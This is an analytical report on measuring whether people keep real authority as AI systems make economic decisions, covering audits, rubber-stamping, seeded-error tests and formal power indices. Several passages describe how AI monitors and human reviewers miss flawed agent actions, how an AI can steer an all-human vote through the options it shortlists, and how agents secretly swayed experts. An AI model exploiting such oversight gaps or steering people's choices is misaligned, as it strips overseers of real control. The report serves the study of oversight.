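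Full records would expose a lot about employees and customers. A log of how long a buyer spent on each offer could help measure human agency, but her employer could also use it to monitor her. Household records would be more sensitive still, since a shopping agent's options might reveal an illness or a pregnancy. Full records could also expose company secrets, since a rival that knew which bids a firm had rejected would know what price the firm was prepared to pay. Companies could keep most of this information and send statisticians only the type of each decision, its value and a code showing whether a person made it. Singh and colleagues suggest that authorised users could query records in several organisations without collecting them all in one place.

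The cost of financial reporting gives some idea of what universal logging would cost. The FCA's *Improving the UK transaction reporting regime* (2026) estimates that firms spend £493 million a year on one set of UK reporting rules, which covers one part of one industry. The regulator is reducing the number of fields from 65 to 52, and expects this and other changes to save firms more than £100 million a year. Most of the fields describe the trade, not who made the decision, so adding a human-or-machine code to reports that companies already send would cost far less than a new system. But most economic activity isn't reported this way, and a detailed record of a 10-cent purchase might cost more than the purchase itself.

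### Corporate decisions and unsupervised spending

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking major corporate decisions made primarily by AI, and the scale of unsupervised AI spending. These measures would avoid much of the burden of logging every decision because they leave most decisions out. However, they suggest both in a single sentence and give no method for calculating either.

A large company makes few major decisions in a year, so auditors could examine each one by hand. They would need a fixed list of what counts as major, perhaps including acquisitions, factory closures, new product lines and any investment above 1% of annual sales. Without this list, a company could call a decision minor once software had taken it over.

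The word "primarily" is harder to apply. Suppose a company's board votes on all 40 of the company's major decisions in a year, but in 30 cases AI prepared the only proposal and the board adopted it unchanged. The AI share could be anywhere from zero, based on who voted, to 75%, based on who wrote the proposals. The true figure depends on what the directors would have done if they had disagreed with a proposal. If companies set their own test, as trading firms do for primary responsibility, most would probably report zero.

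Auditors could record facts about each decision that are easier to check: who first proposed it, how many alternatives reached the board, whether a person prepared any of them, and what changed between the first proposal and the final version. An investor could learn more from seeing the number of human-prepared alternatives fall from 60 a year to five than from a company's claim that its board remained in charge.

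Unsupervised spending should be easier to measure because payments leave records, but somebody still has to define supervision. A company might give 1,000 agents a limit of $100 a day each and require no approval below it. Together they could spend $36.5 million a year without anyone looking at a purchase, although a manager chose the limit and could change it. Neither "supervised" nor "unsupervised" fully describes this spending, because the manager set the limit and the agents chose what to buy within it. It would be clearer to publish both the amount agents spent without approval of individual purchases and how much of that a person reviewed afterwards.

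Limits also give companies a reason to split their purchases. If every order above $10,000 needs a signature, an agent can place six smaller orders instead of one for $50,000. Adding up each agent's monthly spending with each supplier would reveal such splitting.

Unsupervised spending could rise without people losing anything important, since companies might just be letting agents buy stationery. This spending becomes worrying if it grows faster than total business spending and spreads from supplies to investment, which determines what the economy can produce later. Spending totals also exclude decisions about prices, dismissals and loans. An agent that set a supermarket's prices could affect millions of shoppers without spending anything.

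Kulveit and colleagues also suggest comparing wealth in industries that rely heavily on AI with wealth in those that rely on people. This would use existing data but be a weak measure of control. A human-run software company can become rich from AI, while a struggling warehouse business may let software make nearly all its decisions.

### Sampling and audits

Statisticians can estimate the human share without a record of every decision. In the example with a million purchases and ten contracts, auditors could examine all ten contracts and a random sample of 1,000 purchases. Suppose they confirmed that people had chosen the contracts and found that, contrary to what the company believed, people had also chosen 30 of the sampled purchases. That is 3%, with a margin of error of about one percentage point. Applied to all the purchases, 3% comes to $1.5 million, which raises the human share by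 value from 50% to 51.5%. The margin of error on that share is only about half a point, even though the auditors examined 1,010 decisions instead of 1,000,010.

A national statistics office could use the same method across many companies. It might examine the largest decisions in full and randomly sample the rest within lending, hiring, purchasing and construction. It could also leave out most small companies without losing much information. In two of the EU reporting systems that ESMA reviewed, non-financial companies make up about 55% of those that must report but account for less than 10% of the trades.

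If a company logs only the decisions its staff know about, auditors who sample from that log will miss decisions that agents make without the staff's knowledge. For purchases, bank payments would be a better list to sample from. Auditors could choose payments at random and ask the company for a record of the decision behind each one. If it couldn't explain 200 out of 1,000, that would be evidence of weak human control. For loans and job applications, the sample should come from all applications received, so that it includes refusals.

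Auditors could then compare the log with a short interview. They might ask the bakery's director what she wanted from the vans, which offers she considered and why she rejected the cheapest. The interview should follow soon after the decision, before she forgets or invents her reasons. The logs need to be kept longer than the AI Act's six-month minimum, which could expire before anyone knew whether a new factory was worth building. EU trading firms keep their transaction records for five years.

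In some systems, auditors could also test this more directly by loading the information that an agent had at the time, changing what the person asked for, and seeing whether the agent chose something else. If the director had asked for diesel vans and the agent would still have recommended the same electric ones, her request made no difference. Gong and colleagues replayed all 48 of their test cases, but they reran only the fixed rules that allowed or blocked a payment. An AI model may give a different answer each time, so auditors would have to run it repeatedly, and they would need access to the same version. AI companies regularly withdraw old models, which gives auditors another reason to work quickly.

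Companies may behave differently if they know which decisions an auditor will examine. A bank could give the ten loans selected for audit a careful human review while software decided the other 10,000. Auditors should therefore choose their sample only after the bank has made its loan decisions, and take the logs from a system that the bank's lending staff can't edit.

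## Testing whether human approval changes anything

A company can keep an honest and complete log and still not know whether its people affect the results. An entry marked "approved by a person" shows that someone with the right to refuse did not refuse, but not whether she read the proposal or would have noticed a bad one. *Rubber-stamping* means approving proposals without examining them closely enough to find a reason to refuse. Someone who rubber-stamps has formal authority over every decision but no real authority, because she would approve any proposal, whatever it contained.

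Lawmakers rely heavily on human approval. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes human oversight as the safeguard that every legal regime relies on, including EU data protection law and the AI Act, and raises the question of what must be true of the human for that safeguard to be real.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim

Many American states require a company doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum investigated how the insurer Cigna did this. Software checked each test or treatment against a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna would pay for it. Former employees said that doctors then signed off on rejecting the mismatched claims in batches, without opening the patients' files.

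Internal records showed that doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or 100 hours in total. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours, or roughly 75 doctors working full time for the same two months. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February, about 3,000 every working day.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them, but declined to give details. In a later statement, Cigna (2023) said that the process used simple code-matching software, not AI, and covered about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It said these denials made up less than 1% of its claims and came after treatment, so nobody went without care, and most patients paid nothing extra. Cigna also argued, according to OPB, that automatic processing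 gave medical directors more time for complex reviews. These are reasonable points about how much harm the system did, but none includes a different figure for the time doctors spent.

Cigna officials set the policy that determined the outcome, and software applied it. In 2014, officials considered adding a nerve test to the list. They estimated that Cigna would turn down 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid, saving about $2.4 million, and they added the test. The doctors' signatures met a legal requirement but, if the records are right, changed almost nothing. An auditor who looked only at the signatures would have wrongly attributed the decisions to the doctors.

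### Investors who vote as their advisers recommend

Shareholders vote on company directors, executive pay and other proposals. Large investors own shares in thousands of companies, so they buy voting recommendations from proxy advisers. Two firms, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, dominate this business. Some investors follow the advice mechanically, a practice known as robovoting. *Proxy Advisors and Market Power*, a Manhattan Institute report by the law professor Paul Rose, identified 114 institutional investors that voted in lockstep with one of the two firms in 2020. These investors held more than $5 trillion in assets, although robovoting was already declining, according to the report.

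Investors generally deny that they have handed over their votes. They say that advisers' recommendations guide them but that they make their own decisions, according to a 2018 post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Overall agreement rates can't settle this, because most proposals are routine. Suppose an adviser recommends voting for 95 proposals and against five, and an investor follows the advice on all of the 95 but only two of the five. The investor has agreed with the adviser 97% of the time but rejected its advice on most of the contested votes.

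Large investors do behave somewhat like this. Alliance Advisors, a consultancy, found that they followed ISS's recommendations to vote against a proposal only about 41.5% of the time at large British companies and 51.5% at German ones. Taylor reports in *Top FTSE 100 Institutional Investors Alignment with ISS & Glass Lewis* that only one of 15 investors agreed closely with ISS on these votes in Britain. He takes this as evidence against "blind following" of ISS, and it is good evidence of that. But an investor that always voted with company management would also reject every recommendation to vote against management, and could do so without reading anything.

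Some investors are now replacing the advisers with AI. JPMorgan's asset management arm, which manages more than $7 trillion, cut ties with both firms in January 2026 and replaced them with an internal AI platform called Proxy IQ. Fortune (2026) describes this as the first such move by a major asset manager. The platform analyses data for more than 3,000 annual meetings and gives recommendations to portfolio managers, according to *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026). In an overview of the move towards AI platforms, *Proxy Advisors* (2026) notes that Wells Fargo has also said it wants to "take more direct responsibility" for its votes.

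The change removes an outside company's influence, but portfolio managers may have no more say than before. If each of 3,000 meetings had ten proposals, they would receive 30,000 recommendations a year, most of them within a few months in spring. They could consider only a few hundred carefully. Whether they direct JPMorgan's votes depends on whether those few hundred are the important ones, and on what they would do if the platform made a wrong recommendation.

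### Why the override rate misleads

The override rate is the share of an AI system's proposals that human reviewers reject or change. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux, a researcher at the policy institute, suggests watching this rate for signs that people are losing agency, along with how much time they have to decide and how wide the AI's responsibilities are. He stresses long-term trends over single readings.

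The difficulty is that the override rate depends on both the AI system and its reviewers. Let *e* be the share of the AI's proposals that are wrong, *d* the share of those errors that reviewers catch, and *f* the share of sound proposals that they wrongly reject. Then

override rate = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*.

The first term counts justified rejections and the second counts mistaken ones. Very different workplaces can have the same total:

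| Workplace | AI errors (*e*) | Errors caught (*d*) | Sound proposals rejected (*f*) | Override rate | Proposals that are wrong and go through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good AI, careful reviewers | 2% | 100% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Poor AI, inattentive reviewers | 20% | 10% | 0% | 2% | 18% |
| Good AI, reviewers who reject at random | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 1.96% |

A change in the override rate over time is also hard to interpret. If the rate falls from 6% to 1%, the AI may have improved, or reviewers may have stopped reading the decisions they approve.

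An automated system can make fewer errors while its human reviewers catch a smaller share of them. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) tested people who check whether face-recognition software has wrongly matched two different people. Stricter settings produced fewer false matches, but the remaining ones were harder to spot, and at the strictest setting reviewers' detection rate was less than half what it was at looser settings. In a hypothetical case, errors fall from 10% to 1% of proposals and the detection rate falls from 60% to 25%. The errors that get through drop from 4% to 0.75% of proposals, which is good for everyone the decisions affect. But the share of proposals that reviewers correct also drops, from 6% to 0.25%, so removing the reviewers would make little noticeable difference.

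### Planting errors to measure detection

A seeded-error test isolates *d*. Auditors insert known errors into the material under review and count how many the reviewers catch. They can measure *f* the same way, by including proposals they know to be sound and counting how many the reviewers reject.

Measuring both how many errors reviewers catch and how many correct recommendations they reject matters because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of AI systems that oversee other AI systems, reports a 99% detection rate alongside wrongful rejection of 58% of correct recommendations. It also records whether the overseer named the rule that the proposal had broken, which helps separate understanding from general suspicion. The same check would work for human reviewers.

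Once auditors know *d* and *f*, the override rate becomes useful after all, because they can rearrange the formula to estimate how often the AI is wrong:

*e* = (override rate − *f*) / (*d* − *f*).

Suppose reviewers override 5% of an AI's proposals. If they catch 41% of planted errors and reject 1% of sound proposals, then about 10% of the AI's proposals are wrong, and 5.9% of all proposals are errors that reviewers approve. This assumes planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones.

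Regulators have used such tests for years. Pistillo and colleagues point to two American examples. The Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray feeds and measures how often the screeners spot them. Clinical laboratories must process test samples whose results the assessor knows but the laboratory doesn't. They must process these alongside samples from real patients or face sanctions.

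Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a seeded-error test of people approving an AI agent's actions. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command ever ran. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

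An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was about to make this check the default for many customers, so it had a commercial interest in people doing poorly. The testers were also working in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, so they might have been less careful than usual. Still, their detection rate of 13.6% would have to be much higher to be reassuring. The software developer Willison points out that even the automated check would have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

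Anthropic's figures from ordinary use show that the override rate alone would have revealed little. Users approve 97% of permission requests, so the override rate is 3%. If they caught dangerous commands as rarely as the testers did, and refused nothing else, about 22% of all commands would have to be dangerous to produce that rate. That is hardly believable, so most refusals probably have other causes, such as a user changing her mind. When Claude presents a plan instead of a single command, users reject it 39% of the time. They may care much more about the overall plan than about the individual steps, which fits the evidence that people make most planning decisions themselves.

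People do better when they expect threats. In *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, a blog post about an online game, players missed about a third of the threats over 40,000 plays. The game's author admits that several commands were ambiguous. One command read a settings file that is dangerous to expose if it contains passwords but mostly harmless otherwise. Experienced reviewers disagree about such cases too. When people labelled 125 agent actions as risky or not for *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), their agreement was only moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). Auditors can fairly plant only errors that almost everyone would recognise on a close look, so *d* measures whether reviewers catch clear mistakes but is a poor measure of their judgement in disputed cases.

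### Measures for AI companies

Apollo Research's report on AI companies handing work to their own agents proposes several tests of this kind. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to plant flaws, such as a code change that secretly weakens a program's security, across all the work their agents do. The companies would then report what share of the flaws got past both the AI systems that monitor the agents and the people who review what those systems flag.

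This would measure safety well, but to measure human agency the companies would need to report what the monitors catch and what people catch separately. Suppose they plant 1,000 flaws, the monitors flag 900 and people find 20 of the other 100. The combined miss rate is 8%. A year later, better monitors flag 990 and people find none of the remaining ten. The miss rate has fallen to 1%, although people now find nothing that the monitors miss.

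A second measure is the time it takes to review and fix a problem. Pistillo and colleagues divide this time into three parts: from the agent's action to the monitor's flag, from the flag to a person's review, and from the review to a remedy. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, these took 15 minutes, three minutes and two and a half hours, which is long enough for an agent to do a great deal. The delay could also grow quickly in an emergency. Reviewers who handle 50 cases a week would need almost two years to clear 5,000 flags, though a company would presumably add reviewers or speed them up.

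The third measure concerns decisions that a company has promised to leave to people, such as whether to start a very large training run or release a system. Auditors would submit deliberately flawed proposals from AI agents and record how many the responsible people overrode. This measure comes closest to testing whether people at the top of a company have real authority, but there would be few test cases. If executives caught three of five flawed proposals, their true detection rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Auditors could learn more from each case by asking the executives to explain their objections.

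The estimate that human safety reviewers see less than 0.01% of agent activity comes from the companies' own figures. Anthropic reports that its monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, from which Pistillo and colleagues calculate a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. People review about 50 of these, or between 0.00005% and 0.0001%. OpenAI's published figures imply that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding sessions go to review, and the headline estimate uses the top of that range.

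People may still look at some of the other 99.99%. The estimate leaves out engineers who read their own agents' work, and Anthropic's figures cover only its most-used internal platform. Reviewing a tiny share can also be enough if the monitors send people the right cases and reviewers judge them well. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of how well reviewers judge these cases. Anthropic has said that it did not evaluate its human review step extensively, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work.

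### Automation bias in recent experiments

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it. It is one reason reviewers miss errors, and small changes in how people work affect it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They corrected fewer of its errors when correcting them took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. An employer could therefore unintentionally lower *d* by letting staff approve a proposal with one click but requiring a written explanation for every rejection.

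*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work, describes a stricter way to measure the bias than counting missed errors. Researchers look for cases in which someone first judged correctly on her own and then switched to the machine's wrong answer. This excludes people who would have made the mistake anyway. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used a similar design to compare people at the US Military Academy with the general public. Participants identified something, saw advice and could then change their answer. They switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% to 9.0% of cases, depending on the sample.

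Those rates are low enough to suggest that people don't simply obey machines. Committing to an answer first may have helped, and Boudreaux says that in his own work he also sets out his ideas before asking a model anything. But the experiment counted only people who acted on bad advice. It could not count those who missed a problem because the AI hadn't mentioned it, which is the more likely failure for someone who approves proposals all day.

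Experience does not reliably protect reviewers from being misled. The Transmitter describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer assistance, and the six most skilled readers found fewer of the difficult cancers with it. In another study, a manipulated asking price influenced estate agents' valuations as much as students', but the agents, unlike the students, largely denied it. Interviews alone would therefore be a poor test of whether expert reviewers are rubber-stamping.

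Better displays don't necessarily make people's checks more accurate either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of an AI agent that operates a computer. With the usual display, a long list of the agent's steps, they missed small errors with large effects. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

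Sometimes reviewers lack the information they need to judge an action. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as a problem of detecting signals, in which reviewers can notice and interpret signs of trouble only if those signs are available to them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents mishandling people's files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the request for approval showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A short command to run a script can look routine whatever the script contains, so closer attention from users would not have solved that problem.

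Seeded errors work only where there is a right answer, and many of the choices that direct an economy, such as whether a town should have a hospital or a railway, have none. For these choices, auditors could instead vary what the AI recommends. In a trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, researchers had secretly assigned each AI agent an option to favour, and people chose that option 86% of the time. Some people would have picked the same option without encouragement, so auditors need a comparison, which they can get by assigning recommendations at random. Suppose 100 managers each choose between two suppliers of similar quality, and the AI recommends the first supplier to half of them and the second to the other half. If 90% of managers choose whichever supplier the AI recommends, the recommendation determines most of the choices. If about half do, it makes little difference. An employer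 could run this test on choices between options that the AI rates as nearly equal, where changing the recommendation would do little damage.

### Reviewers who know about the test

One objection to all these tests is that people behave differently when they suspect they are being watched. Pistillo and colleagues accept this and think seeded tests probably overstate how much reviewers catch in real life. If so, a low score is more informative than a high one. Anthropic's testers, for example, knew they were being evaluated, though not for what, and still approved most of the dangerous commands.

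Planting errors also makes errors more common. If one proposal in 1,000 is really wrong and auditors add one planted error for every 50 proposals, reviewers will see about 21 times as many errors as before and may look harder as a result. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), which makes no direct claim about people, similarly found that an AI reviewer checked more lines of a company's financial statement when it was given a higher error rate. Auditors can reduce the problem by planting fewer errors over a longer period. At one planted error a day, they would have about 250 after a year, enough to estimate a detection rate to within roughly six percentage points.

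### When checking less is sensible

Low review rates and short review times aren't always signs of neglect. Under the instructions in *Counting the Bandages*, checking one line took three minutes and a missed error lost ten hours. Checking every line took 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of statements contained an error. A reviewer who trusted a system with a lower error rate and approved its work unread would be acting sensibly, much like the uninformed principal in Aghion and Tirole's model. Partial checks were still valuable. The AI reviewer caught none of the planted errors without looking anything up, 32% with one look-up, 48% with three and all of them with nine.

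Choosing what to check can also improve detection. *Oversight Has a Capacity* argues that a person who gets five requests a day can read each one carefully, while a person who gets five hundred will probably be approving everything by the three-hundredth. Detection by Anthropic's testers fell as their sessions went on, which supports this. By this reasoning, Cigna could defend having software handle simple claims if its doctors actually used the time for the difficult ones.

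In targeted review, people never see the errors that the AI fails to flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates checks on payments in an American food assistance programme. Even if the AI found every error of the kinds it could detect, reviewing only the flagged cases would bring 21 jurisdictions to their target for payment errors. Adding ordinary review of unflagged cases would raise that to 27. An employer can test its targeted review by planting errors that the AI is unlikely to flag and seeing whether anyone finds them.

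### Errors that people catch and institutions ignore

A reviewer can notice a mistake and still change nothing. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a forum post, suggests exposing rubber-stamping by sending overseers examples they ought to flag. One reply objects that such tests miss institutional failures, since an institution may respond slowly to a correctly identified problem or avoid responding for fear of legal liability. If a bank's reviewers catch 80% of wrongly refused loans but their managers reverse only a quarter of those refusals, the bank corrects 20% of its errors. Auditors should therefore follow each planted error until somebody corrects it or the deadline for doing so passes.

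At Cigna, the main chance to correct a denial was an appeal. One patient, himself a physician, appealed when the company refused to pay for a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency, although the test was meant to find out whether he had one. An independent reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test, and Cigna paid. The company had estimated that only 5% of people would appeal. At that rate, 300,000 denials would lead to 15,000 appeals, and the other 285,000 would stand no matter how carefully reviewers examined the appeals.

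## Formal measures of who can settle an outcome

Tests of human approval usually assess one reviewer at a time, but boards and committees make many of an economy's largest decisions. A board's members can all still be human after AI systems begin writing its shortlists. Mathematicians, economists and computer scientists have developed several ways to measure who could settle an outcome if they wanted to.

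### Counting the groups that can decide

In the RAND report *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose a way to measure collective agency. They use social choice theory, which studies how groups turn their members' preferences into joint decisions.

A model of this kind has members, options, each member's ranking of the options, and a rule that turns the rankings into a group decision. A coalition is *decisive* if the group chooses one option over another whenever everyone in the coalition prefers it, whatever the other members want. A decisive coalition is *minimal* if removing any one member would make it no longer decisive. In a five-seat committee that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten of them.

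Moon and Boudreaux suggest tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. They also describe how people can lose agency when they leave deciding groups, when AI systems join those groups, or when AI systems control which options people see.

Suppose two of the five people on a lending committee leave and nobody replaces them. If the other three decide by majority, there are now three minimal coalitions of two. These coalitions are still all human, but two people can now settle a decision that used to take three. If the bank's rules still require three votes, the only minimal coalition is all three members, and any one of them can block a loan.

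If AI systems take over seats instead, the size and number of minimal coalitions stay the same and their composition changes:

| AI seats out of five | All human | Two people, one AI | One person, two AIs | All AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

With five seats and majority rule, each seat given to an AI system lowers the average number of people in a minimal coalition by 0.6. People's ability to settle outcomes on their own falls much less evenly. The first AI seat removes six of the ten all-human coalitions. With two AI seats, the three remaining people can outvote the AI systems if all three agree. With three AI seats, the AI systems can settle any outcome on their own, and people need at least one AI vote to settle anything.

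Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for high-stakes matters such as critical infrastructure. Depending on its wording, such a rule could still let AI systems block proposals. If the committee needed four votes out of five and had two AI seats, every decisive coalition would include people, but the two AI systems could stop any proposal by both voting against it.

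### An all-human vote on options that AI chose

An AI system can also determine a result without having a seat on the body that decides. Suppose five people on a regional investment board must choose between a port, a railway and a data centre.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Port | Railway | Data centre |
| Two | Railway | Data centre | Port |
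| One | Data centre | Port | Railway |

The port would beat the railway by three votes to two, the railway would beat the data centre by four to one, and the data centre would beat the port by three to two. An AI system studies the proposals and sends the board a shortlist of two. It can get any of the three results by leaving out the project that would beat the one it favours, even though every member votes for the option she prefers. Counting coalitions would not reveal this influence, because there would still be ten possible three-member majorities, all human.

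A different way of counting does detect this influence. *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) describes a person's power through her *menu*, the set of outcomes she could get by changing her own choice while everyone else's stayed the same. The AI system's menu contains all three projects. Once it has shortlisted the port and the railway, each of the three people who vote for the port has a menu of two, because switching would change the result. The other two each have a menu of one.

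To use this method, an auditor needs to know what the AI system left out. In his RAND interview, Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three mechanisms, because people don't know about options they never see.

AI systems can have a similar effect by arguing for one of the visible options. In the trial mentioned earlier, from Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin's *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, 50 experts in estimating cause and effect from data usually chose the option that their AI agent secretly favoured. A coin flip had decided which of two defensible options each agent would favour. Each expert was formally a decisive coalition of one, but the agents' leanings on four analytical decisions were enough to predict 82% of the experts' final recommendations on whether to continue a policy, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. When the experts explained their choices,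 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent.

### A single coalition that decides everything

Moon and Boudreaux identify a formal end state of this erosion, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Older theorems give conditions under which a group has such a coalition. They assume that the group's rule works whatever its members prefer, respects unanimous preferences, and ranks any two options using only the members' rankings of those two. They also assume that the group's preferences are consistent, so that if it prefers the port to the railway and the railway to the data centre, it prefers the port to the data centre. Under these assumptions, the members shared by any two decisive coalitions also form a decisive coalition. In a finite group, repeatedly taking this overlap leaves one smallest decisive coalition. *Generic Impossibility of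 Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Noguchi, 2010) builds on a result by Bossert and Suzumura that links this kind of consistency to this coalition structure. If the group must also rank every pair of options and treat ties consistently, the smallest coalition is one person, which is Kenneth Arrow's result about dictatorship.

The investment board avoids having a single minimal coalition because its preferences go in a circle, which also lets the AI system choose the winner. In *Hayek, Arrow, and the Problems of Democratic Decision-Making*, Boettke and Leeson find a similar trade-off in the work of both Hayek and Arrow, in which only a single will can guarantee coherent choices.

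A single minimal coalition can therefore exist without AI being in charge. Five people who decide everything unanimously form one, and so does a founder who owns every share in her company. The end state means human disempowerment only if few or no people belong to the coalition. The end state also requires the same coalition to settle every choice. In today's economy, by contrast, a board that can close a factory has no say over anyone's mortgage.

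The coalition structure doesn't make the end state permanent either, since the five people could switch to majority voting tomorrow. Boudreaux expects it to be irreversible for practical reasons. AI systems in control would have to agree to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing the systems would be expensive.

### How often one vote matters

The Penrose–Banzhaf index measures the power of a single member. For a yes-or-no vote among *n* members, it is

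*b* = (combinations of the others' votes in which her vote changes the result) / 2ⁿ⁻¹.

On the five-seat committee, a member's vote decides the outcome when the other four split two against two. This happens in 6 of the 16 combinations of their votes, so *b* is 37.5%.

Lionel Penrose invented the measure, and John Banzhaf revived it in 1965 after most people had forgotten it, according to *Banzhaf Power in Hierarchical Voting Games* (Randolph, Goktas and Greenwald, 2024). Banzhaf calculated that a voter in California had 3.312 times as much power in the American electoral college of 1964 as a voter in the District of Columbia.

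The index is most useful where members have different numbers of votes. Suppose three shareholders own 50%, 49% and 1% of a company, and a decision needs more than half the votes. The largest owner's vote changes the result in 75% of the possible combinations of the other two owners' votes, while each smaller owner's vote does so in 25%. The owner of 1% has as much power as the owner of 49%, because either can give the largest owner a majority and the two of them can't form a majority without her.

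*Power and Control in Complex Networks* (2026) describes a related measure, the Shapley–Shubik index, as a key tool for studying corporate control. A member's index is the share of all possible voting orders in which that member's vote settles the matter. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025), which applies the Banzhaf index to the International Monetary Fund, cites evidence that Shapley–Shubik tends to underestimate the largest member's influence when there are a few big shareholders and many small ones.

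Both indices can mislead if analysts treat every AI seat as a separate voter. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) points out that a few models may in effect make decisions that millions of different people used to make. If two seats on the five-seat committee run the same model and always agree, they act as one member with two votes. Their joint vote then changes the outcome in 75% of the possible combinations of the other members' votes, while each person's vote does so in only 25%. If three seats run the same model and always agree, the model decides every outcome.

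People who rubber-stamp the AI system's recommendations have the same effect. If the committee has one AI seat and two of its four human members always vote with the AI system, the system controls three of the five votes. Someone counting from the official membership list would still find four all-human coalitions. Auditors should therefore compare voting records with the AI system's recommendations before calculating anyone's power.

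The Banzhaf index also counts every combination of votes equally, although many boards approve nearly everything unanimously. It measures the power that the voting rules give a member, which may be much more than she uses. A computer can check every combination for a committee of 20 almost instantly, but the calculations can become difficult for very large bodies. *Control by Deleting Players from Weighted Voting Games Is NP^PP-Complete* (2025) examines how hard it is to decide whether removing some members would change another's index, and nobody knows a fast general method for doing so.

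### Measures of control over the future

Some computer scientists measure power without any reference to votes. *Empowerment*, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, measures how much an agent's actions can affect what it later observes. The agent can be a person, an animal or a machine. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, motivate it with the question of whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes even if they had no bottle to open, because it gives them another option. The formula is

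empowerment = max *I*(*A*; *S*),

where *A* is the agent's action, *S* is what it senses afterwards, and *I* is the information that one carries about the other. The maximum is over all the ways of choosing actions. The unit is the bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. If eight buttons reliably produce eight different results, empowerment is three bits. If they all do the same thing, it is zero.

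Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, measure the ability to achieve many different goals, which they call POWER:

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

To calculate the measure for a situation *s*, an analyst draws many random goals, each assigning a value to every situation. *V* is the highest total value the agent could achieve from *s* for a given goal, with later rewards counting for less according to *γ*, a number between 0 and 1. *R* is the value of already being in *s*, which the agent gets without doing anything. The formula's first factor keeps the total from growing just because the future is long.

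If each situation's value is a random number between 0 and 1, someone stuck in one situation forever has a POWER of ½. Someone who can choose between two permanent situations has a POWER of ⅔, because the larger of two such numbers averages ⅔. These results depend heavily on which goals the analyst assumes. Turner and colleagues note that if the only goal is to reach a dead end, the dead end has the most POWER. An economist using this measure would have to decide which goals people might have and how common each one is.

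### A remote control with unlabelled buttons

The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* imagines an AI giving someone a remote control to the universe without explaining the buttons, and suggests that this person isn't particularly empowered. Suppose the remote has eight buttons, each leading to a different permanent outcome, and the person can press only once.

If eight buttons each produce a different outcome, empowerment is three bits whether or not the buttons have labels, because the formula measures what the buttons can do. POWER is 8/9, the average of the highest of eight random numbers between 0 and 1, because it is calculated as if the person always presses the best button. But someone who presses a button at random gets an outcome worth ½ on average, the same as if the buttons didn't work.

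Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, compare empowerment with a measure by Heitzig and Potham that handles this case better. For each goal *g*, an analyst estimates the probability *C*(*g*) that the person would achieve it if she tried, given how she would actually behave. In its simplest form, her *individual power* is

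log₂ Σ *C*(*g*).

The full version gives extra weight to goals she can achieve reliably. The table shows the simple version for the remote, with each of the eight outcomes as a possible goal. If the buttons don't work, one of the eight outcomes still happens.

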